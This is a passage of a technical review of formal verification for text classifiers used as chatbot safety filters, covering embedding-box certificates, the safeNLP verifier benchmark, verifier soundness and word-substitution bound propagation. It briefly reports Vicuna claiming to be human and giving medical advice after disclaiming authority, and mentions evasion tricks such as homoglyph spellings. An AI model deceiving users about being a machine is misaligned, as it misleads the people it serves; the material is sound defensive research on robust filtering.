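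A better test would use questions that were not used to draw the boxes. Only 989 of the 1,417 medical questions in the medical dataset have boxes, which leaves 428 for such a test. The chatbot data probably allow one as well. Casadio and colleagues report 3,400 chatbot boxes, which is the size of the whole class, but their volumes and variant counts fit 2,890 questions, which would leave 510. Kezins and colleagues tested their boxes on held-out toxic texts, and the results varied so much between language models that the outcome here is hard to predict without a test.

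### Sentences with the wrong meaning

A proven box may also contain the embedding of a new sentence from the wrong class. Embedding error is the share of boxes that contain at least one such embedding. To measure it, Casadio and colleagues generated 40,270 variants of chatbot sentences that do not ask about identity and 12,709 variants of questions that are not medical. The highest error was 0.09%, or three of 3,400 chatbot boxes. No medical box contained a sentence from the wrong class with any encoder or head in the study.

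The researchers conclude that the problem exists but is not severe. However, the 0.09% figure somewhat understates it. When they change the head and keep the same boxes, the number of faulty boxes changes from one to three, so the count must include only boxes that the verifier proved for the head in question. The total of 3,400 includes all boxes. The verifier proved 21.89% of them, or about 744, for the head with three faulty boxes, so about 0.4% of its proven boxes are faulty. Those three boxes together contain 101 of the wrong sentences. A user who writes something in one of them could get several wrong answers, each consistent with the proof.

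One of the sentences in these boxes is "You a chump", a shortened form of "Are you a chump?". In another, Vicuna changed the end of a question from "does that make you a computer or an actual human?" to "does that make it a machine or a person". Mistakes in the original labels add to the confusion. The dataset labels "are robot you you a" as not asking about identity because it is ungrammatical, but a rule that reorders words could easily turn "Are you a robot?" into something similar and treat it as a question about identity.

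The clean result on medical questions is more reassuring, but all 12,709 wrong-class variants come from about 1,050 original questions. Text that is not a medical question is a much larger category, and an encoder could place some of it inside the boxes undetected.

A more serious gap in embedding error is that it relies on every variant of a medical question still being a medical question, and every variant of an identity question still asking about identity. A rewording that changes the meaning keeps the original's label, so the measure does not count it.

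To find out how often this happens, two people compared 290 variants with their originals. They judged separately whether the meaning was the same, whether the grammar was acceptable and whether the label was still correct. For rule-based changes, they accepted the label in 85% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset and the person. For Vicuna's rewordings, they accepted the label in 78% and 70% of cases for chatbot questions, and 88% and 74% for medical questions.

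The two often disagreed about which variants had kept their labels, with an intraclass correlation coefficient of only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical judgements. Casadio and colleagues attribute this partly to the chatbot dataset, where it can be unclear which questions call for disclosure. The low agreement makes the exact percentages unreliable and means that two careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence belongs in the box.

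A modest error rate per sentence can affect a large share of the boxes, because each box encloses several rewordings. The two people judged the label definitely wrong for 20% and 24% of Vicuna's chatbot rewordings and were unsure about a few more. If errors occurred independently, a box drawn around five rewordings would include at least one with a wrong label with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% at the lower rate and 75% at the higher one. Errors probably cluster on questions that are hard to reword, which would reduce the share of boxes affected, but that share could still be far above 0.09%.

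The researchers try to filter out bad variants by cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two embeddings. They discard a variant if its similarity to the original is 0.6 or less. With the small encoder, this removes a third of Vicuna's chatbot rewordings and 8% of its medical ones. The filter may well catch some sentences that changed their meaning, but it relies on the same encoder whose ability to separate sentences by meaning is in doubt. If the encoder places a sentence with a different meaning close to the original, the sentence can fall inside the box and also pass the filter. The results also vary considerably with the encoder. The largest one in the study keeps 82% of the chatbot rewordings, compared with 67% for the small one.

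### Changing the encoder

Most of the experiments use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which Casadio and colleagues call s-bert 22M after its number of weights. They repeated the procedure with two encoders based on GPT models, s-gpt 1.3B and s-gpt 2.7B. The datasets and the rules for generating variants stayed the same, but each encoder needed new boxes and a newly trained head, because a proof about one encoder's vectors does not apply to another's.

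The table shows results for the adversarially trained heads after filtering. Recall is the share of sentences in the class of interest that the head flags, and precision is the share of flagged sentences that belong to that class. A footnote in the study swaps these definitions, but the surrounding discussion uses the standard ones.

| Dataset | Encoder | Precision | Recall | Boxes verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
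| Chatbot | s-bert 22M | 85.07% | 98.94% | 21.89% |
| Chatbot | s-gpt 1.3B | 64.93% | 99.65% | 11.27% |
| Chatbot | s-gpt 2.7B | 63.05% | 99.69% | 11.63% |
| Medical | s-bert 22M | 93.13% | 97.17% | 73.47% |
| Medical | s-gpt 1.3B | 84.45% | 95.71% | 20.19% |
| Medical | s-gpt 2.7B | 86.82% | 96.56% | 24.92% |

The larger encoders do worse on everything except recall on the chatbot data, where they gain less than one percentage point but lose a lot of precision. If the test set has equal numbers of both classes, as the dataset does, the head on s-gpt 2.7B flags about 58% of the sentences that do not ask about identity, so a chatbot using it would announce that it is a machine in reply to more than half of all other questions. The head on the small encoder flags about 17% of them.

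Ordinary heads trained on the larger encoders' embeddings reach a precision of 96% to 97% on the chatbot questions, slightly above the small encoder's 95.68%, although their recall is about four points lower. Most of the loss in precision appears with adversarial training on the boxes. The boxes for the GPT encoders have volumes 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger than those for the small encoder. In 30 dimensions, a factor of 10⁵² means sides about 54 times as long. Some of this difference may only reflect scale, since all-MiniLM-L6-v2 rescales every embedding to length 1 and another encoder might produce longer vectors. But if the boxes are also large compared with the distance between the two classes, training the head to give one answer throughout each box will make it give that answer to many sentences from the other class.

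High recall and high verifiability don't show that a filter is good unless its precision is also high. A head that answered "asks about identity" for every input would have a recall of 100%, and a verifier could prove every box immediately. Only its precision of about 50% would reveal that it was useless.

Verifiability depends heavily on the encoder, which is itself unverified. On the medical data, replacing the encoder while keeping the same kind of head and the same verifier reduces the share of proven boxes from 73.47% to between 20% and 25%. A developer who upgrades to a newer encoder should expect to repeat all the measurements, and a larger encoder may make the results worse.

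### The argument for a verified filter

Casadio and colleagues defend this kind of verification on the grounds that a chatbot would use the classifier as a filter in front of the language model. If the filter flags a question about identity, the chatbot discloses that it is a machine, and if it flags a medical question, the chatbot declines to advise. The dangerous mistake is a false negative, where the filter misses a question it should have flagged. A false positive is an inconvenience, because the chatbot discloses or refuses unnecessarily.

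They therefore verify only regions for the class that the filter has to catch. The head flags everything inside a proven region, so it can't produce a false negative there. Sentences with the wrong meaning may still fall in the region, but they only add false positives, which the researchers are willing to tolerate. This argument is valid, and it makes embedding error much less worrying for this kind of filter than for one that certifies sentences as safe.

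The head can still miss questions that fall outside every proven region. On variants of the test questions, the trained heads with the small encoder have a recall of 94.12% for identity questions in the chatbot data and 94.93% for medical questions in the medical data. If the proofs are correct, all of the missed questions lie outside the proven regions. Proving more regions for the same head would not correct these mistakes.

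Adversarial training reduces the number of misses. On the chatbot data, it raises recall on the varied test questions from 71.86% with an ordinary head to 94.12%. This may be the most useful result in the study for someone building a filter. But the improvement comes from training, and the researchers measured it by testing, so the head would be just as good without verification.

The researchers also tested Vicuna itself as the filter, instructing it to give a fixed reply to questions about identity or medicine. It caught only 58% of the identity questions and 70% of the medical ones. It claimed to be human in at least five cases, and it sometimes gave medical advice after saying it was not authorised to. The researchers take these results as encouragement to develop verification, but the results are better evidence for training a separate classifier, since the ordinary heads already had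 a recall above 91% without any proof.

For the chatbot data, the proven boxes cover 21.65% of the variants and leave 78% outside. The researchers argue that this still makes a robust filter because the dataset contains many different wordings of the same question. That variety does help the boxes cover new wordings, but the coverage figure should already reflect this. The researchers also describe a much stricter legal standard, under which a chatbot would in theory have to recognise every question about its identity to comply with the proposed laws.

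A developer could try to close the gap by treating every question outside the proven regions as dangerous. But if only identity questions had proven regions, the chatbot would disclose in reply to everything, which would make the filter useless. To answer harmless questions normally, it would need proven regions for them too. Casadio and colleagues draw none because harmless questions have no common meaning and consist of whatever else people might ask. An identity question could also land in one of these regions, which would cause a false negative inside a proven region.

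The researchers suggest a narrower use for the medical classifier, in which a developer would collect only the questions that experts grade as serious or critical and build verified regions around those. This would focus the work on questions where a wrong answer could injure someone, and leave fewer to check by hand for changes in meaning. One of their example risky questions is "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?". With a proven box around it, the filter would certainly flag every variant whose embedding falls inside. A user who mentions the tablets in one sentence and the wine two sentences later might produce an embedding well outside the box, and whether the filter catches that message would depend on the head's ordinary accuracy.

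## The safeNLP benchmark and what must be trusted besides the proof

Casadio and colleagues turned a sample of these boxes into a public benchmark called safeNLP. It is part of VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, and two tools now decide every query in it. A verifier receives only the benchmark's files. Anything they leave out belongs to the trusted base, the parts that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that no proof checks.

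### What a verifier receives

Each safeNLP instance consists of two files and a time limit of 20 seconds. One file contains a classifier head in ONNX, a standard format for trained networks. The other contains a specification in VNN-LIB, a text format for stating questions about networks. If the toy head from the worked example had one output Y₀ for "asks about identity" and another, Y₁, for "asks something else", its specification would be five inequalities:

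X₀ ≥ 0.4, X₀ ≤ 0.8, X₁ ≥ 0.3, X₁ ≤ 0.6, Y₀ ≤ Y₁.

The first four conditions describe the box and the last describes a wrong answer, so the head is robust if no input satisfies all five. A safeNLP specification has 60 limits on its 30 inputs, plus the output condition. Neither file contains a tokeniser, an encoder or any text.

The benchmark has 1,080 instances, chosen at random from the boxes for the chatbot and medical classifiers. At 20 seconds each, they take exactly six hours, the competition's limit for one benchmark. The two heads have the same shape, so a verifier would accept a medical box mistakenly paired with the chatbot head and return a correct result for that unintended pair.

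### The results of 2025 and 2026

The table gives the results from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), and from Ladner and colleagues for the following year. A tool refutes a box by returning a point inside it that the head misclassifies. The unsolved boxes include those where the tool ran out of time, stopped without an answer or received a penalty.

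| Tool | Proved 2025 | Refuted 2025 | Unsolved 2025 | Proved 2026 | Refuted 2026 | Unsolved 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 433 | 647 | 0 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | – | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 331 | 647 | 102 | 387 | 660 | 33 |
| NeuralSAT | 425 | 645 | 10 | 390 | 573 | 117 |
| Bright | – | – | – | 278 | 659 | 143 |
| NNV | 172 | 176 | 732 | 254 | 645 | 181 |
| CORA | 338 | 644 | 98 | 258 | 639 | 183 |
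| nnenum | 340 | 636 | 104 | 262 | 579 | 239 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | – | 161 | 662 | 257 |
| n2v | – | – | – | 161 | 644 | 275 |
| ACT | – | – | – | 139 | 585 | 356 |
| SobolBox | 795 | 215 | 70 | 0 | 203 | 877 |
| Agate | – | – | – | 162 | 0 | 918 |

In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both scored 100% on safeNLP, but the heads were robust on only 418 of the 1,080 boxes (39%). Each of the other 662 boxes contains a point that the head misclassifies, even though the heads' adversarial training had searched such boxes for such points. The score measures how many questions a tool settles, so it would still have been 100% if the heads had failed on every box.

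Most of the difficulty lies in the proofs. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, looks for counterexamples by following the gradient of the head's output and then tries bound propagation without splitting neurons into cases. It refuted all 662 boxes that any tool could refute, but it proved only 161 of the other 418.

A perfect score establishes 418 conditional statements about text, each of the form "if a text's embedding lies in this box, the head will flag the text". None identifies a text whose embedding lies in the box, and the organisers could have run the benchmark without the encoder. The refutations are no easier to interpret, because the counterexamples, like the safety holes of Kezins and colleagues, may not correspond to any sentence. In their description of the benchmark, Casadio and colleagues suggest that verified models could screen the inputs to larger systems. For that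 to work, every step from a user's message to the 30 numbers must also be correct.

### What each claim depends on

The theorem about the head depends only on the two files and on the verifier.

To apply the theorem to a message on a live service, the user must also trust the tokeniser, the encoder, the pooling, the dimension reduction and the server's arithmetic to give the head the 30 numbers the developer meant by E(s). A fault in any of these is easy to overlook because the proof remains valid and both files stay the same, even though the box now describes the output of a different system from the one running.

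The claim that the service recognises paraphrases also needs the containment condition and correct labels.

### Tokenisation and truncation

Many tokenisers normalise a text before splitting it into pieces, for instance by changing capitals to lower case or removing accents. If the vocabulary contains only lower-case words and the live service skips this step, the tokeniser may replace "Are" with a marker for unknown words. The encoder then receives a different question from the one the developer used to draw the box. An attacker can get a similar effect by writing "robot" with a Cyrillic "о", which looks the same on screen but is a different character.

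Tidying up the text can also provide a guarantee with very little computation. "Are you a robot?" has 12 letters, so there are 2¹² = 4,096 ways to capitalise it. A tokeniser that lower-cases everything turns all of them into the same numbers, so running the system once shows how it classifies all 4,096 texts. This is a small end-to-end certificate, as long as the lower-casing works as described.

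The same string can also be split into tokens in more than one way. A vocabulary that contains "cat", "at" and the single letters allows "cat" as one token, "c" followed by "at", or three separate letters. Tokenisers normally choose between these splits by a fixed rule. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three instruction-tuned language models the questions from 20 benchmarks, split into smaller pieces than usual, and compared the results with the models' normal performance.

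| Model | Performance kept, random split | Performance kept, single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some individual results changed much more than these averages. OLMo's score on a set of difficult school science questions fell from 77.0 to 39.6 with random splits. Models not yet trained to follow instructions produced garbled text when given single characters. An unusual split can also help. Grouping digits in threes from the right instead of the left raised Llama's accuracy on ten-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%.

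These figures show that a network's output can depend heavily on how the tokeniser splits an unchanged string, but the models tested generate text, so we can't infer how far a different split would move a sentence encoder's embedding. A certificate covers every text in a set, so keeping 93% of normal performance on average would not be enough for one, though it may be enough for a chatbot's users. A developer who draws boxes with one version of a tokeniser and serves users with another therefore cannot assume that the boxes still apply.

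Truncation has a more predictable effect. all-MiniLM-L6-v2 discards everything after its 256-piece limit, so two messages with the same pieces up to that point get the same embedding and the same class. Running the system on one message that fills the limit therefore shows how it will classify every continuation of that message, provided the added text starts after a space so that it cannot change how the tokeniser splits the last word. This guarantee is exact and covers an enormous number of texts, but users would not want it from a safety filter. If someone describes their week at length and then asks whether two medicines are safe together, the filter classifies only the description of the week.

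The limit is also configurable. Lowering it to 128 on the live service would not change the embeddings of short questions, so a quick check with the original dataset would probably not reveal the difference. However, the service would cut off the ends of messages whose lengths fall between the two limits.

### The encoder and the 30 coordinates

The comparison of encoders showed that a developer who replaces the encoder must repeat every measurement of coverage and error. The same can be necessary if another company hosts the encoder and updates it.

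Pooling is simpler but can also go wrong. To process several messages together, software usually pads the shorter ones with filler pieces, which the mean should leave out. If the mean includes them by mistake, a message's embedding depends on the length of the other messages in its batch, so the same question could fall inside the box in one batch and outside it in another.

The step that shortens the embedding from 384 numbers to 30 uses a table of 30 × 384 = 11,520 numbers and an average vector of 384 more, nearly three times as many numbers as the verified head contains. Another weakness of the table is that principal component analysis finds directions but does not determine which way along each one is positive, so two software libraries can give opposite signs for the same data and both be correct.

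In the toy example, reversing the first coordinate moves "Are you a robot?" from (0.6, 0.5) to (−0.6, 0.5). Its score falls from 0.7 to −1.7, so the head outputs "asks something else". The developer can avoid this by saving the original table and always reusing it. Testing a few known sentences would also reveal the mistake immediately, so it is less dangerous than an encoder update that moves every embedding slightly.

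### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions and subtractions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the next number the format can store is 100,000,008. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. An encoder adds up long lists of numbers in every layer, and the order can depend on the processor, the software library and the number of messages in the batch. The same sentence may therefore get slightly different embeddings on two machines.

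Lower precision makes the differences larger. A 16-bit format stores a coordinate near 0.05 to the nearest 0.00003, and similar rounding errors arise at every earlier step of the calculation. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory, is better treated as a change of encoder.

Errors this small matter because Casadio and colleagues draw the boxes so tightly that every face touches at least one sentence. In a box of sixteen sentences, roughly the number per question in their study, each sentence has a 2/16 chance of setting one of the two limits in any given coordinate. If the 30 coordinates were unrelated, only about 2% of the sentences ((1 − 2/16)³⁰) would touch no face.

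If a sentence touches a face of the box, a tiny random error moves it outside about half the time. A sentence therefore stays inside the box with probability (1 − 1/16)³⁰, or about 14%. On this estimate, moving the encoder to another machine would put 86% of the sentences outside the box the developer drew around them. The head would almost certainly give the same answers, since its scores would barely change, but the theorem would no longer cover those sentences.

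The remedy, as in the toy example, is to widen the box by more than the largest expected error before running the verifier. Some boxes may then fail verification, and the user has to trust the developer's estimate of the error. These drawbacks seem small compared with the benefit of a guarantee that still holds on a different machine.

A related problem is that many verifiers treat the head's arithmetic as exact, while the live service rounds its numbers. A proof might correctly show that the right class leads by at least 0.000000001 everywhere in a box, while rounding on the server produces a tie or reverses the order. To rule this out, the proof has to show a lead larger than the worst possible rounding error, or the verifier has to include rounding in its bounds. PyRAT's developers claim that it includes rounding in its bounds when it runs on a CPU. In 2025, running on a CPU, it proved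 331 of the 433 provable boxes, so requiring protection against rounding need not rule out most of the certificates.

The competition's organisers met the same problem when they checked counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues found that the head could give different outputs for the same counterexample on different hardware, so a point that violated the specification on one machine might satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the 2025 results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of 0.000001.

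Tolerance is risky because it can change the property being checked. If the constant in the toy head is −1.0999999, the lowest score in the box is 0.0000001, at the corner (0.4, 0.3), and the head is robust. A tolerance of 0.000001 on the inputs also admits the point (0.399999, 0.299999), just outside the box, where the score is −0.0000029. One tool could then prove that the head is robust while another returned a counterexample that was accepted.

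For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required every counterexample to lie inside the box, with no tolerance. The organisers then ran the network on that point with fixed software versions, on the CPU of whichever machine the tool's developers had chosen. If the output also violated the specification without any tolerance, the counterexample counted as correct and could overturn another tool's claim of a proof. If the output fell short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its counterexample could not be used against other tools. The organisers acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but that the verdicts still depend on the software that produced them.

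The stricter check may explain some of the penalties on safeNLP. NeuralSAT received none in 2025 and 86 in 2026, although both competition reports list the same version of its code. Searches for counterexamples often end on a face of the box, where rounding can place the reported point just outside it. If this happened, the penalties are weak evidence about the quality of NeuralSAT's proofs.

### Bugs and false claims in verifiers

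Anyone with the head can check a counterexample by running the head on it once. Checking that no counterexample exists is much harder, and the user normally has to trust the program that reports this result.

SobolBox can report false proofs even if the program has no bugs. It estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled points and an optimisation search, and reports a proof if no wrong answer falls within that range. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound". In 2025, SobolBox received credit for proofs on 795 safeNLP boxes under the strict scoring. α,β-CROWN had refuted 647 of the 1,080 boxes, so at most 433 could be proved, and at least 362 of SobolBox's claims were almost certainly false. With the small tolerance, its credited proofs fell to 413 and its penalties rose from 21 to 403. The other tools' safeNLP results were the same under both rules.

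The scoring missed these claims at first because a tool loses points for a false proof only if another tool produces a counterexample that the organisers accept. On the 2026 benchmark for vision transformers, ACT reported all 200 possible proofs and α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool refuted any instance, because the benchmark's designers had removed the instances for which they could find counterexamples. ACT's proofs may all have been correct, but a program that always printed "proved" would have received the same score.

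To catch such errors, the competition includes problems with known or hidden answers. One benchmark converts 100 logic puzzles into small networks, half built to have a counterexample and half to have none. Another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. In 2025, NeuralSAT claimed 12 proofs on SoundnessBench and CORA claimed 18. All 30 were accepted with no tolerance but counted as wrong with a tolerance of 0.000001. Even α,β-CROWN received one penalty on SoundnessBench in 2026. The organisers also penalise missing counterexamples, so a penalty does not always mean that a tool claimed a false proof.

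A correct algorithm can still fail because of the software around it. The first version of VNN-LIB had no complete definition of its syntax, so each team wrote its own program to read the files, and these programs differed in what they accepted. Agate's program could not handle strict inequalities. A separate bug corrupted Agate's counterexamples, and the tool finished with 661 penalties on safeNLP. The specification can also be wrong. If the developer swaps the two output numbers, the verifier may prove that the head always gives the answer the developer was trying to exclude.

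The evidence for the safeNLP verdicts is strong. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck agree on the totals, with no penalties, and each of the 662 refutations comes with a counterexample that others can check. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months, mostly by having a language model write the code, so it is unlikely to share many programming errors with α,β-CROWN. But the two tools share some bounding methods, so a mistake in the underlying mathematics could affect both.

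A better solution would be for verifiers to write proofs that a much simpler program can check. For the toy head with two ReLU neurons, the proof could record that splitting the first neuron at z = 0 gives a lead of at least 0.3 on one side and exactly 0.5 on the other. The checker would only have to confirm that the two cases cover the whole box and that the arithmetic is right. The user would then trust the short checker instead of the verifier. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring competitors to supply such proofs is a longer-term goal.

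### What pinning can and cannot settle

Developers can guard against accidental changes by pinning, which means recording the exact version of every component and refusing to run any other. They usually identify each version by a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that almost certainly changes if the file does. The table shows how much this helps.

| Part | Claim that needs it | Effect of pinning |
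|---|---|---|
| Head, box and output condition | Head theorem | Prevents mix-ups between files |
| Verifier | Head theorem | Fixes the version, including any bugs |
| Tokeniser, vocabulary and length limit | Live vector matches E(s) | Settles it if the developer runs the encoder |
| Encoder weights, pooling and dimension reduction | Live vector matches E(s) | Settles it if the developer runs the encoder |
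| Rounding on the server | Live vector matches E(s) | Reduces differences but may not remove them |
| Variants used to draw the boxes | Paraphrases get the right class | Fixes the list but not its meaning |
| Labels | Paraphrases get the right class | Fixes the labels but not their accuracy |
| New paraphrases landing in the box | Paraphrases get the right class | None |

Developers who rent an encoder from another company cannot hash its weights, but they can regularly send it a fixed set of sentences and compare the embeddings with stored copies. This would reveal most updates, although it cannot prove that the embeddings of other sentences are unchanged. Even on the developer's own machines, rounding is hard to keep fully consistent because it can vary with the number of messages in a batch, which depends on how many people are using the service.

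Pinning helps ordinary testing as much as verification, since test results also apply only to the system that produced them. A hash can confirm that a box was drawn using "Are you a root?", but it cannot supply facts about language, so a person still has to decide whether that sentence belongs there. The two people who checked Vicuna's rewordings rejected or doubted many of the labels, so this part of the trusted base probably contains many more errors than the verifier does.

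### Writing the encoder into the specification

The first version of VNN-LIB could not express conditions that combine several inputs or involve several networks. Version 2.0, which appeared in 2026, can express both, which would let developers verify some components that they otherwise have to trust.

Dimension reduction would be the easiest because it is linear. A developer could merge it with the first layer of the head and give the verifier a network with 384 inputs. The 60 limits would then apply to weighted sums of those inputs, which the old format could not express. The proof would be about as difficult as before, and the developer could no longer use the wrong table without changing the verified network.

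A specification could also name the encoder and the head as two networks and require the encoder's output to be the head's input. The property to prove would be that no permitted input to the encoder leads to the wrong class. This would not need a box or a separate containment condition, because the property would cover the whole calculation. The tokeniser would remain in the trusted base, since it is an ordinary program and not a neural network, and the permitted inputs would be sequences of piece numbers. Synonyms are easy to describe this way if each is a single piece, because the specification can list the allowed numbers at each position. Typos are harder, since they can change the number of pieces.

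No current tool is likely to solve such a specification for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Some of the 2026 benchmarks exist only in the new format. Several tools did well on the ones built from the aircraft collision networks, but those networks have about 13,000 weights each, and the encoder has roughly 1,700 times as many. The specification could still be worth writing, because any counterexample would be a sequence of pieces that the developer could turn back into text and run through the live system, whereas a counterexample in safeNLP is only a list of 30 numbers.

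## Word-substitution certificates that include the word embeddings

A verifier can already start from text if the developer replaces the pretrained encoder with a small network and limits the perturbation set to word substitutions. The network begins with a table that holds one vector for each word in its vocabulary. Two papers from 2019 showed how to extend a proof from that table to the predicted class.

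### From a synonym list to a proof

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia et al., 2019) gives every word in a text a list of permitted substitutes. An attacker may replace any number of words, each with a word from its list. Each list contains up to eight near neighbours of the word, based on word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart, and a language model filters out substitutes that would make the text much less plausible. The median review in IMDB, a dataset of film reviews labelled positive or negative, has 10³¹ permitted versions, too many to run the classifier on each one.

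The number of word vectors involved is much smaller. A 200-word review with eight substitutes per word uses at most 1,800 of them. Since a word has the same vector wherever it appears, the developer can look up every vector that could occur at a given position and draw the smallest box around them. If S(i) is the set of words allowed at position i and φ(w) is the vector for word w, the limits for coordinate j are

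ℓᵢⱼ = min φ(w)ⱼ and uᵢⱼ = max φ(w)ⱼ, over all w in S(i).

The containment condition therefore holds by construction. In a transformer's output, by contrast, changing one word can move the vectors at every position.

Suppose a film review reads "truly great film" and each word has two substitutes. The vectors in the table are fictional.

| Original word | Substitute | Substitute | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
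| truly (0.2, 0.1) | really (0.1, 0.2) | genuinely (0.3, 0.2) | [0.1, 0.3] × [0.1, 0.2] |
| great (0.9, 0.2) | good (0.6, 0.1) | fine (0.4, 0.3) | [0.4, 0.9] × [0.1, 0.3] |
| film (0.1, 0.4) | movie (0, 0.5) | picture (0.2, 0.6) | [0, 0.2] × [0.4, 0.6] |

A small linear model adds the three word vectors to get a pair (A, B). The lead of "positive" over "negative" is 2A − B + 0.2. For the original review, A is 1.2 and B is 0.7, so the lead is 1.9.

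Adding the three boxes shows that A lies between 0.5 and 1.4 and B between 0.6 and 1.1 for every permitted version. The lead is smallest when A is lowest and B is highest, which gives 1.0 − 1.1 + 0.2 = 0.1. This is above zero, so the model classifies all 27 versions as positive, and the developer has an end-to-end certificate for them.

The smallest lead among the actual versions is 0.2, for "really fine movie". The bound is only 0.1 because the third box has a corner at (0, 0.6), where no word lies. If the model's constant were 0.05 instead of 0.2, the bound would be −0.05 and the proof would fail, even though the model would still classify all 27 versions correctly.

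Here the developer can remove the error by calculating what each word adds to the lead before taking the minimum. "Movie" adds −0.5 and "picture" adds −0.2, so the third position contributes at least −0.5, and the bound rises to the true 0.2. Jia and colleagues use the same idea when they pass each pretrained word vector through a trained layer and draw the boxes around the results. When they left out this layer, or drew the boxes before it, they could not train a convolutional network to a proved accuracy above 52.2% on their development reviews.

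### Passing the boxes through a deeper network

Most of the networks have further layers, which need the interval rules described earlier for weighted sums and ReLU. Jia and colleagues add rules for multiplication and for softmax, the function that turns scores into proportions. The product of two ranges lies between the smallest and largest of the four products of their endpoints. A softmax proportion is largest when its own score is at the top of its range and every other score is at the bottom of its range. With these rules, the method also covers small attention models and LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time and update a running state by multiplication.

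At the last layer, the verifier takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and subtracts the highest possible score for any other class. If this worst-case margin is positive, the text is certified. The whole procedure is called interval bound propagation, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines its goal as a lower bound on the differences between scores. Bounding the differences directly can give a tighter bound than bounding each score separately, because anything the scores share cancels out.

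The boxes let an attacker change every word at once, which is more than some users need to guard against. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, allow at most δ substitutions. They take every version of the text with one substitution, multiply each version's displacement from the original by δ, and use the smallest convex region containing the original and these scaled points. For δ = 2, the region contains every text with two substitutions because the sum of two displacements equals the average of the same displacements after each is doubled.

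This region is not always better than the boxes. In the toy review, replacing "great" with "fine" lowers the lead by 1.1. For δ = 2, the region includes a point where that loss is doubled, and the lead there is 1.9 − 2.2 = −0.3. The proof therefore fails, although the boxes certify every version of the review. The region should help more with long texts, where the boxes allow for dozens of simultaneous changes.

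### Training against the worst-case margin

Interval bounds prove almost nothing about a network trained in the usual way, so both groups build the bound into training. For each text, Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the loss,

where the loss measures how wrong the network is and κ sets the weight given to the worst case. In the toy example, the standard logistic loss is 0.14 at the original lead of 1.9 and 0.64 at the worst-case bound of 0.1. Training therefore has much more to gain from the worst case, which it could improve by changing the model's weights or moving the vector for "fine". Jia and colleagues begin with shrunken boxes and gradually expand them to full size. Using full-size boxes from the start reduced the convolutional network's proved accuracy by five percentage points.

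The next table gives their results on 1,000 IMDB reviews and on the 9,824 test examples of SNLI. Each SNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In these pairs, the attacker may change only the second sentence. Proved accuracy is the share of texts for which the bound guarantees the correct class for every permitted version. Accuracy under attack is the share for which the network stays correct on every version that a search algorithm tries.

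| Dataset and network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional | With random swaps added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional | Against the bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, averaged word vectors | Against the bound | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Against the bound | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| SNLI, summed word vectors | Against the bound | 75.0% | 72.7% |
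| SNLI, attention | Ordinary | 40.3% | 1.4% |
| SNLI, attention | Against the bound | 73.7% | 72.4% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures, because a search can miss harmful swaps and a bound can fail to certify texts that are safe. For the convolutional network trained against the bound, the two figures differ by less than one point. Verifying this network on 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours on the same reviews.

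This training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews to 81%, from 89% with ordinary training. On SNLI, the accuracy of the network that sums word vectors fell from 83% to 79%. The convolutional network reached only 86% even on its training reviews, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that tighter bounds or better optimisation might.

Huang and colleagues could check many of their results without relying on bounds. For SST, a dataset of sentences from film reviews, they allowed up to three swaps per sentence, using synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases. No test sentence had more than 5,136 versions, so they ran the classifier on every version. Training against the bound raised the share of sentences with every version classified correctly from 69.8% to 76.5%, but lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.8% to 81.7%.

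They also trained classifiers that read individual characters, using typos that replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. The results show why accuracy under attack can't replace a proof. A network trained on adversarial examples kept 74.9% accuracy under attack with up to three typos, but checking every possible combination of those typos lowered this to 25.8%. The network trained against the bound scored 73.1% on both measures.

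A developer who needs protection only against three synonym swaps in a short sentence could keep a frozen encoder and check every version the same way. At the 1,000 texts a second assumed earlier, checking 5,136 versions takes about five seconds. Longer texts or more swaps require bound propagation.

### Moving synonyms closer together

Interval bounds get looser when the vectors of synonyms are far apart. Huang and colleagues noticed this when they switched to word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together, which increased the examples they could verify by up to 33.2%. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) based a training method on this observation in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*.

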